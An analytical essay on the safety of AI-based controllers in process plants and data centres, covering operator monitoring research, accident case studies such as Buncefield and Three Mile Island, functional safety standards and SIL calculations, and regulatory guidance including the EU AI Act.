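Monitoring is also difficult because, according to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

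A computer may also process more variables, and process them faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The Trane controller scored up to 100,000 candidates per cycle, so nobody could have checked its choice in real time.

Good control can hide a developing fault. If a heat exchanger gets dirty, a controller may compensate by increasing the water flow, so the temperature looks normal until the pumps reach full speed and the plant has no spare capacity left.

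Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She drew on earlier research on process operators and pilots and did not report a new experiment.

### What happened when the automation failed

Later researchers tested parts of this argument in the laboratory. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, distinguishes complacency, which means checking the automation too little, from automation bias, which means giving too much weight to a computer's advice. Complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the computer did not report, or to follow wrong recommendations. The review found that training and instructions do not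 prevent automation bias, which is a concern for plants where operators approve an AI's recommendations.

The best-known summary of the evidence on how operators take over from automation is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It found that more automation improves performance while it works but makes performance worse when it fails. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. Three of the meta-analysis's authors later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues).

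The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 that it always went with a lower one. In the table, situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
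|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently people did worse, but not by how much. A takeover two seconds slower could produce the same ranking as one two minutes slower.

Results also varied widely between experiments. In one, an expert system took over a navigation task. When it failed, people who had relied on it more took longer to decide what to do and had lower situation awareness (the correlation was −0.84 for both measures). But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), more automation was associated with better situation awareness (+0.60) and made almost no difference to performance after a failure (+0.03).

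The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this change, its correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This would be important for learned controllers, which choose actions even in advisory mode, but it appears to come from only two experiments.

Most participants were students, but Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. As Wickens and colleagues describe the study, crews used a computerized procedure system with different degrees of automation while a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse and had better situation awareness.

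Wickens and colleagues object that the study did not test what happens when the automation itself is wrong, because the procedure system kept giving correct help after the valve failed. They also point out that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings did show the predicted problem. The first objection is convincing, because a learned controller may well help a crew through a pump failure and still leave them badly prepared for a fault in its own constraint model.

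In a separate exchange with another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that laboratory results cannot predict how people will perform in complex plants, because these differ in kind from simple ones. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces.

### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

More recent experiments have tested AI advice in a simulated control room. The EU-funded Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems project (CISC) used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with three faults. About half had an AI system that identified the fault and recommended what to do.

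The system had its own simple safety envelope. A probabilistic model based on the physics of the process recommended a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. A reinforcement learning agent then proposed an exact value, such as 5.6, which the system used only if it was inside the range.

The table shows the average time from the start of the fault until the participant switched the affected control from automatic to manual.

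| Fault | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Temperature control fails, with many alarms | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The advice saved more than two and a half minutes on each of the first two faults. On the third, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Participants with the AI were less frustrated, but their overall workload was about the same.

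The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness when questioned during the task, although a questionnaire after each fault found no difference. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through the ordinary procedures take longer but learn more about the situation. They recommend using the AI mainly when time is short.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four control-room set-ups using data from 87 of its 92 participants. One group had no special support, one had prioritized alarms, one had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures, and one had both of these plus AI advice. The AI advice again led to faster recovery from the two simpler faults. In the third fault, where alarms flooded the screen and the reactor could overheat, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not have a significantly lower failure rate than the group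 with on-screen procedures (p = 0.18).

Prioritizing the alarms seemed to help with the third fault, where fewer people failed than in the group without support (p = 0.034). But this was one of 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance. The AI comparison also does not independently confirm the 2024 results, because the two papers appear to share participants.

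Neither paper describes a test in which the AI gave wrong advice. The results therefore show what good advice can do for inexperienced operators, but not whether they would have noticed bad advice. Their lower situation awareness is a reason to worry that they might not have. An experiment could test this by having the AI misidentify one fault in ten.

### Five minutes in a server room

An override works only if there is enough time for it. The condition is

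time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ (limit − alarm temperature) / heating rate

Suppose a server room heats up by 1°C a minute after it loses cooling. The alarm sounds at 27°C and the limit is 32°C, so the operator has five minutes to restore cooling. The operator notices the alarm at once, but needs three minutes to diagnose the fault and four more to restart the cooling. By then the room is at 34°C, 2°C over the limit, even though the operator made no mistake.

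| Arrangement | Time available | Time needed | Temperature when cooling returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator diagnoses, then restarts | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 34°C |
| Same, but alarm at 25°C | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 32°C |
| Automatic restart at 27°C | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 31°C |
| Slow process, heating 1°C an hour | 5 hours | 7 minutes | 27.1°C |

An earlier alarm leaves no time to spare and would probably cause more false alarms. An automatic restart succeeds because it does not wait for a diagnosis, but it may restart a machine that stopped for a good reason, so the chiller's own protections have to remain active.

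Average times can also be misleading. If engineers cut the restart to 90 seconds, the operator would need four and a half minutes on average, which is within the limit. But if diagnosis times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute, about 31% of overrides would still come too late. Real times can vary more. In the CISC experiment, participants with AI advice took 107 seconds on average to switch the pressure control to manual, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds. Those without advice took more than four and a half minutes, nearly all the time available in the server room.

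In the slow process, the operator has hours to call a specialist, compare sensors and try a small correction first. This time helps only if someone knows there is a problem. If a limit sensor is faulty, the alarm may not sound, and the process can stay over its limit for days.

### Hazards that nobody specified

Operators can use information that the controller does not have. They may hear a pump bearing grinding or know that contractors have covered an air intake. They may also recognise a violation of a limit that nobody had listed, as in the Trane trials, so a person may be the only safeguard when a limit is missing.

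*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises engineers for treating variation in how people work as a weakness to control. It argues that training, procedures and automation would rarely work without people's ability to adapt. Bainbridge similarly argued that written procedures cannot cover every situation, so companies train operators to follow instructions but still rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps.

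Researchers cannot easily measure how often people notice a hazard that nobody thought of, because scoring a response requires a fault whose correct solution is already known. Experiments on taking over from automation may therefore understate operators' value. But operators can also step in when they should not. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

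### Ways to make overrides work

Bainbridge advised responding automatically to faults that develop within seconds, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she advised against building the plant. Automatic disengagement follows this advice only if control passes to a fallback controller that can handle the situation, because a person taking over would have only seconds to respond.

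Automatic shutdown is a good solution where it is simple and cheap, but a server room needs continuous cooling. Operators there might gain time with a practised response, such as starting every available fan before they look for the cause. Bainbridge recommends practising such responses frequently on a realistic simulator.

To maintain other skills, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. If a learned controller saves 10% of a plant's energy and operators take over for one hour in eight without saving any, the overall saving falls to about 8.75%. This practice helps operators keep their feel for the plant in normal conditions, but it does not prepare them for a rare fault. Trainers can use simulators to present faults that they know about but trainees do not. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge proposes teaching general problem-solving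 strategies rather than fixed responses.

Operators could also practise rejecting wrong recommendations in the simulator rather than on the real system, where deliberately added errors would teach them to distrust it. Keeping a person involved in every decision does not always help. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

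Another option is a display that shows people what the automation is doing. According to a presentation published by NASA, this can improve their response to failures without giving up the automation's benefits. That is plausible, but the 2014 meta-analysis found no relation between the type of display and performance after a failure, although it had too few studies to rule one out. Bainbridge also wondered whether people learn less about a process from a display that is very easy to read.

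For a learned controller, a useful display would show the current mode, the forecast for each limit and how far recent forecasts were from the readings. It would also show a measurement from a separate sensor to help the operator spot a faulty sensor.

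## Accident reports on shared faults and failed intervention

Accident reports describe unplanned faults in plants where several safeguards should have been working at once, whereas researchers choose the faults in their experiments. Learned controllers played no part in the accidents at the Buncefield fuel depot, the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the Milford Haven refinery or Microsoft's data centres in Sydney. But the sensors, switches, alarms and people that failed there are the kinds of safeguard a plant relies on when its constraint model is wrong.

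### A stuck gauge and a disabled switch

Tank 912 at Buncefield, north of London, had two instruments to prevent overfilling. A gauge measured the fuel level, displayed it in the control room and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. If the fuel rose past all three, an independent switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves. The times below come from *Buncefield*, the official report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards.

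| Time, 10–11 December 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | Petrol starts to flow into the tank |
| 03:05 | The gauge sticks, and the displayed level stops rising |
| 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the roof, and the switch has not acted |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour cloud explodes almost immediately |

The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. The control room staff usually waited for an alarm before acting on a filling tank. All three alarms took their reading from the stuck gauge, so none sounded.

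The switch failed for a different reason. Staff raised a lever on it to test the alarm without filling the tank, and returned the lever to horizontal for normal use. The lever also had a lowered position for tanks where the same model detected low levels, but on Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers left it off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. Without the padlock, staff could leave the lever lowered after a routine test, or it could fall by itself, and either would disable the switch.

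The two faults were physically unrelated, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site kept poor records of faults in both. The gauge had stuck 14 times in 102 days. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and did not always log the problem. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often disabled. One supervisor had asked for a second switch because the gauge could not be trusted.

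The supervisors had two and a half hours to notice the frozen reading. Their screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows. People elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors could not see its flow rate, which rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The screen also had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. To stop the flow by hand, a supervisor would have had to phone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

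A simple calculation could have exposed the stuck gauge. At 550 cubic metres an hour, two and a half hours of filling adds about 1,400 cubic metres, almost a quarter of the tank's capacity, yet the display showed no change. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that the gauge software could raise an alarm if a tank's actual movement differed from its intended movement, but staff had not set this function up correctly for Tank 912. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, however, an alarm for inconsistent level and filling data was a feature of later versions. Both accounts could be right if the later versions made a fuller check.

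### Valves that were not where the panel showed them

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, operators cut back a safeguard that was working. A relief valve had opened as designed when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but it then stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position.

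Emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor to regulate its pressure. They had learned to keep this tank from filling completely, so they reduced the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The level was misleading because the leaking valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps could have replaced water three times as fast as that, but the operators had reduced their flow to less than a third of the leak rate. Much of the reactor core was left without water and was severely damaged. If the operators had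 left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

Other instruments pointed to the leak, but more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind. There had also been a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences.

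A valve display also misled operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted several units. A valve at the outlet of a distillation column stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators kept feeding the column, so it filled with liquid and overflowed into the flare system, which normally burns off waste gas. About five hours after the disruption began, a pipe in the flare system broke and released around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

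In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.3 seconds. If one of them had spent three minutes diagnosing a single fault, 77 more alarms would have arrived in that time. Even if each alarm had its own sensor, they all relied on the same two people to respond.

### Thirteen chillers to restart by hand

The Sydney failure also began with lightning. At 08:41 UTC on 30 August 2023, a strike on electrical equipment 18 miles away caused a brief drop in voltage, which shut down chillers in several Microsoft data centres. According to Microsoft's later review, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages*, some chillers restarted automatically, but 13 did not. Technicians went up to the roofs and restarted them one by one, moving from one data centre to the next.

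By the time staff reached the last five chillers, the water in their loop was too hot for them to start. A built-in protection prevents a chiller from starting when the water is above a certain temperature, because the heat could damage it. The five chillers served two data halls, which kept getting hotter. At 11:34, nearly three hours after the voltage drop, staff began remotely shutting down the servers still running there. With less heat entering the loop, the water cooled enough for the chillers to start, and they were running again by 12:12.

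The two halls had seven chillers and needed four. According to Microsoft's preliminary findings, reported in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out*, the voltage drop stopped all five that were running, and only one of the two on standby worked. On those figures, restarting any three of the five early enough would have given the halls the four they needed, but the technicians dealt with eight other chillers first.

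In its preliminary report, Microsoft called the three night staff "insufficient" for a campus of that size, and it temporarily raised the team to seven. It later said that the three were only the people available to reset chillers, and that staffing would have been sufficient if they had restarted the chillers with the highest heat load first. By Microsoft's own account, then, the order of work may have been a bigger problem than the number of people. But an Uptime Institute executive told Data Center Dynamics that it would take a formal calculation to decide whether three or seven was enough.

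The chillers' protection worked, but it also blocked the recovery of the data halls. Shutting down the servers resolved this conflict but interrupted the service they provided. The heat damaged some storage equipment. Some data was unavailable despite being stored in several copies, because the same cooling failure had left all the machines holding those copies off or broken.

### What the failed safeguards had in common

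| Accident | Safeguards that failed together | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Buncefield | Three level alarms | One gauge |
| Buncefield | Level alarms and independent switch | Maintenance contractor and poor fault records |
| Three Mile Island | Emergency pumps and operators | The belief that a high pressurizer level meant enough water |
| Milford Haven | Alarms and operators' response | A false valve display, and two people to handle every alarm |
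| Sydney | Five running chillers | The power supply and a restart function that did not work |
| Sydney | Copies of stored data | The same cooling |

Of these failures, only that of the three alarms at Buncefield came from a shared sensor. A designer could have found that weakness on a wiring diagram, but not the missing padlock or the operators' belief about the pressurizer. Causes that such a diagram does not show are a problem for safety calculations that give numerical credit for independent layers. Physical separation from the ordinary control system does not ensure independence either, since the Triton attack of 2017 reached a plant's safety controllers.

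External conditions can also make safeguards fail together. ARIA (2015), a study of French industrial accidents that automated systems caused or made worse, treats weather and the loss of outside utilities separately from system design. In Sydney, lightning many miles away stopped chillers at several data centres at once. A learned controller, its fallback controller and the equipment they both command may all depend on the same power supply.

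### What a learned constraint model would change

A constraint model for a tank like the one at Buncefield would forecast the level from the latest reading and the inflow. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the level in a 6,000-cubic-metre tank rises by 2.3 percentage points in 15 minutes. If the gauge sticks at 70% and the limit is 95%, the model forecasts about 72.3% in every cycle, so the program allows filling to continue even while petrol pours from the roof. An ensemble would not help, because all its networks start from the same false reading.

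The same model could expose the fault if software compared each forecast with the reading 15 minutes later. Each reading would be 2.3 points below the forecast. If the model's usual error were 0.5 points, four such misses in an hour would be almost impossible to explain by chance. An alarm then, at about 04:05, would have left an hour and a half before the overflow. For a single tank, engineers can make this check just by multiplying flow by time. A learned model is more useful where no simple formula exists, as in a building with several chillers and a changing load. Either method requires the inflow, which the Buncefield supervisors did not know.

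Retraining could gradually disable this check. Each time the gauge stuck, the log would show fuel flowing in while the level reading stayed constant. After 14 such periods, a model retrained on the whole log might treat a constant reading during filling as fairly normal. Engineers would have to find and remove the faulty data before retraining, and at Buncefield nobody had logged all the faults.

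The model would not have detected the disabled switch. Below its trip level, a high-level switch sends the same signal whether it works or not, so the operating data contain no sign of the fault. A learned controller can also make a plant depend on such a switch more often by running closer to the limit. At Buncefield, supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the highest gauge alarm when storage was short. A controller rewarded for moving more fuel would use that space whenever its limits allowed.

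At Three Mile Island, a model trained on normal operation could easily have made the operators' mistake, because in normal operation a high pressurizer level does mean that the system has plenty of water. Disagreement within an ensemble trained on the same data would probably not reveal the mistake. Training on simulated accidents could help, but only if the simulator includes the right ones. The simulator used to train the plant's operators could not reproduce the conditions of the accident.

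The accident also shows a limit of letting operators override everything. In Google's 2018 design, operators' commands take priority over the AI's, which is sensible when the AI is wrong. At Three Mile Island, however, operators mistakenly overrode emergency pumps that were working correctly. A plant owner can let operators stop the learned controller at any time but make the separate protection system harder to stop, for example by requiring a second kind of measurement first. At Three Mile Island, comparing the water's temperature with its pressure would have shown that it was boiling. Such a rule could also lead to damage if the protection system acts wrongly and operators can't stop it quickly.

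A learned controller is vulnerable to the Milford Haven fault if it uses a valve's commanded position as an input. If the valve sticks, the model predicts a change in flow that doesn't happen, and the controller may keep sending commands that do nothing. A flow sensor downstream of the valve would reveal the fault. Forecasts could help with the flood of alarms by warning operators before a limit is reached or by identifying the most urgent problem. But if software raised a separate alarm for each predicted violation, a controller like the one in the Trane trials, with 24 observation constraints, could add up to 24 alarms.

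In Sydney, handing control to the old rules would have achieved little, because the chillers were off and neither controller could start them. A learned controller could have made the situation worse beforehand by keeping the water warmer to save energy. If the loop warms by 0.2°C a minute once the chillers stop, a setpoint 2°C higher gives technicians ten minutes less before the water is too hot for a restart. A constraint model that predicts only 15 minutes ahead and assumes that the chillers keep running would not account for this lost time. Engineers could allow for it by setting a fixed cap on water temperature, based on how long a manual restart takes.

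### The missing record for learned controllers

One web search and one news search in December 2026 found no accident or near miss involving a learned plant controller. The searches did not cover the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, so this is weak evidence that none has occurred. The news results were mainly about deployments and products, such as Evonik's article of 16 November 2026 on how AI helps Evonik Oxeno save energy in its chemical plants.

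A fuller search would still find only events that someone had reported. McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database in *When AI Systems Fail* and asked readers to submit reports. RISI, a public database of incidents in industrial control systems, has paused updates, and its last was in January 2015, before Google began testing AI on live cooling plants.

Near misses are especially likely to go unreported. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* starts from the definitions used in aviation, where an accident causes substantial damage or loss of life and an incident substantially raises the risk of one. If a learned controller pushed a distillation column towards a dangerous pressure and an interlock stopped it, that could count as an incident. The company might log it as an ordinary shutdown, and nobody outside would hear of it. Even after a serious accident, investigators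 could correctly blame a stuck valve without asking why the controller had been running so close to the limit.

Limited deployment also makes the lack of reports less informative. The 3/n bound for failure-free hours applies here too, except that only publicly reported incidents count. If learned controllers have run for N plant-years in total and a fraction r of serious incidents becomes public, the bound on λ, the yearly number of such incidents per plant, is

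λ ≤ 3 / (N · r)

The real values of N and r are unknown, but the table shows how much they matter.

| Plant-years of operation | Share of incidents made public | Rate still compatible with no reports, per plant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | One every 17 years |
| 50 | 10% | One every 1.7 years |
| 400 | 100% | One every 133 years |
| 400 | 10% | One every 13 years |

American nuclear power stations had operated for more than 400 reactor-years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The near miss at Davis-Besse was more informative than most of those years because it showed the mistake that operators were likely to make. The manufacturer and the nuclear regulator both investigated the near miss, but neither told other power stations what operators should do if the same valve stuck open.

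## What functional safety standards and regulators accept

Learned controllers have not run long enough for anyone to measure their accident rate, so engineers have to estimate it. They multiply the rate at which something goes wrong by the chance that each safeguard fails. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) limit how much risk reduction engineers may claim for each safeguard. IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electronics or software in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. The reasoning also works for a chiller plant, even where neither standard applies.

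### Integrity levels and the evidence behind them

The standards start from the safety function, a single protective task such as closing a feed valve when the pressure passes 20 bar. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how reliable it has to be.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures allowed, if needed more often or continuously |
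|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One every 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One every 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One every 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One every 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For hardware, engineers can calculate the chance of failure. Suppose a pressure switch develops hidden faults at a rate λ of 0.02 a year, and technicians test it every T years. A hidden fault lasts for half the test interval on average, so the chance that the switch is broken when the plant needs it is about

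λT/2

The chance that the switch is broken is 1 in 100 with yearly tests and 3 in 100 with a test every three years. If the owner adds a second switch, tests both yearly and lets either one trip the plant, the chance that both are broken falls to about 1.3 in 10,000, provided their faults are independent. But if 10% of faults disable both switches at once, the chance is about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from these shared faults, and a third identical switch would hardly reduce it.

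Software does not wear out. It makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, so a yearly test does not renew it. IEC 61508 has no equivalent formula for such errors. It lists techniques for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software, and the list gets stricter as the safety integrity level rises.

The standards codify expert judgement, and the evidence behind them varies in quality. Field records of failed sensors and valves support the hardware calculations. The software techniques and the powers of ten that separate the SILs come mainly from committees of engineers, who drew on practice and past accidents. When Britain's HSE analysed 34 control-system incidents, it traced 44% of them mainly to errors in the specification, which supports the standards' emphasis on careful written requirements. The analysis does not show that software built to SIL 3 fails a tenth as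 often as software built to SIL 2. The calculations are also valid only if staff keep the equipment in its documented condition, which staff at Buncefield did not do.

### How much credit ordinary control can earn

Engineers may credit a safeguard with reducing the accident rate only if it can stop the accident by itself. It must also work despite the initial fault and the failure of any other credited safeguard.

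IEC 61511 is strict about ordinary control systems because owners build and modify them with less care than safety instrumented systems. Unless the control system meets the standard, engineers must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 11 years or so, even if its record is better. They may claim at most a tenfold reduction in the accident rate from a safeguard within it, such as a limit check or an alarm. If a failure of the control system starts the event, they may count only one safeguard within that system, and it must be separate from the part that failed.

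The credit for a learned constraint model therefore depends mostly on where it sits.

| Position of the model | Most credit it could earn |
|---|---|
| Inside the learned controller, with the same sensors and training data | None |
| In the ordinary control system, with separate sensors and software | A factor of ten |
| Inside a safety instrumented system | More than ten, if it meets the full requirements for its level |

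The constraint model in the Trane trials belongs in the first row. The same ten networks predicted both energy use and the readings that had limits. If their predictions about a pump are wrong, the same error can lead the controller to choose an unsafe setting and the constraint model to approve it, so the two count as a single failure in the calculation.

A model in the last row would have to satisfy software rules that assume engineers can compare a program with a complete specification. A network trained on logged data has no such specification for most of the situations in which it will run. In a table of software techniques, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A designer could still use a technique with that rating but would have to justify it. The entry refers to fault correction, which is different from forecasting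 a temperature.

The statistical guarantees for learned models do not translate directly into integrity levels either. SIL 1 allows a safeguard to fail on up to one in ten of the rare occasions when the plant needs protection. A conformal margin with a 5% miss rate does not necessarily meet that limit, because the 5% is an average over all decisions, most of them harmless.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

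Layer-of-protection analysis is a simple and widely used way to add up the credit. Suppose a learned controller sends an unsafe command once a year. That is not an especially pessimistic figure, since even the four-year record at ENEOS is compatible with a failure every 16 months. A limit check and an operator response each fail one time in ten, and a safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred. If all three are independent, the number of accidents a year is

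1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one every 10,000 years. Now suppose the command was unsafe because the controller's temperature sensor reads low. If the limit check uses that sensor, it will approve the command, so it earns no credit.

| Safeguards that use the faulty sensor | Calculation | Accidents a year | Safety system needed to get back to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | Fails 1 time in 100 (SIL 1) |
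| Limit check | 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | Fails 1 time in 1,000 (SIL 2) |
| Limit check and operator's alarm | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 | Fails 1 time in 10,000 (SIL 3) |

One shared sensor makes accidents 100 times as frequent, even though every safeguard is installed and nothing else has failed. If the safety system also used the faulty sensor, there would be an accident every year. The owner could compensate with a SIL 3 safety system, which IEC 61511 requires to keep working after any single hardware fault, but giving the alarm its own sensor would usually be much cheaper.

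Most plants are somewhere between these cases. If a fifth of the unsafe commands come from the shared sensor and the rest have other causes, the rate is

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00208

The sensor then causes 20% of the unsafe commands but 96% of the accidents, so an engineer who studied only the commands would probably look for the problem somewhere other than the sensor.

Even the accident rate in the first row may be too low. The alarm and the limit check often run on the ordinary control system. If the learned controller counts as part of that system, only one of the two may earn credit, and the rate is 0.001 even with separate sensors. The operator's one-in-ten failure rate also assumes enough time to respond. In the server-room example, where 31% of overrides came too late, the operator would fail at least 31% of the time, so the accident rate would be at least 0.00031.

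Engineers can also count a safeguard twice without noticing. If the figure of one unsafe command a year comes from operating records, it already includes the benefit of the constraint model, which was blocking commands during that period. Crediting the model with a further tenfold risk reduction would make the plant look ten times safer than it is.

### Guidance written for AI

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 give little guidance on learned models. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main attempt to fill this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The fixed limits and interlocks on ENEOS's column are an example of conventional protection around an AI controller.

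TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot meet them fully, but engineers can find other methods that give enough assurance. For Class III, no such methods are known. A small linear model with a proven error bound might be Class I, while a large network trained on logs from a narrow range of conditions could be Class III until someone finds a convincing way to test it. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains no requirements, and a supplier cannot certify a product against it.

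TS 22440, the successor to ISO/IEC's 2024 report, is meant to add requirements. These will be in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, a project that began in May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance on the same three uses, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is a collection of examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed in April 2026. In August 2026, BSI still listed the 2024 report as current.

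In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial plants, and that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. The warning about language models does not automatically apply to a small network that forecasts water temperature, because the agencies' stated concern is that language models invent plausible but false information.

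In its voluntary guidance, CISA also advises owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and to add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly cover office and business computing.

Nuclear regulators have been similarly cautious. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper discusses managing an AI system according to the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy, as summarised in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. A learned model that recommends a maintenance date would therefore need less scrutiny than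 one that moves a control valve. A briefing by the regulators, published by WINS (2024), lists existing safety and security engineering principles among the main considerations. But the paper sets no failure rate that an AI system must meet, and ONR (2024), the British regulator, says the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance.

### European law

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. AI in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, is also high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body must assess the product.

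*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only to optimize performance does not have a safety function. However, a component is still a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people or property.

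The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The table shows how the Commission's draft guidance on products and its *Critical Infrastructure* examples treat systems like those in industrial plants.

| AI system | Draft treatment | Reason |
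|---|---|---|
| Predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | Safety function | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | High-risk | It directly protects people and the building |
| Forecasts demand to optimize an electricity grid | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Existing safety systems still work independently |

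By this reasoning, a controller like the one in the Trane trials would probably not be high-risk. It saves energy, most of its limits concern comfort or efficient operation, and the chillers have their own protection. The ENEOS column would fall outside the infrastructure category even if it were in Europe, because synthetic rubber is not on the list, though the product rules might still apply to parts of the column.

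The boundary is less clear for software that warns operators. One example in the draft includes anomaly detection in an electricity grid if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown. Another excludes anomaly detection if a human operator checks the results. A single product could fit both descriptions. Whether a product is in scope also depends heavily on how its supplier describes it. A company that advertises its constraint model as accident prevention takes on duties that a competitor might avoid by calling the same model an energy optimizer, although the competitor would still have those duties if the model's failure would endanger someone.

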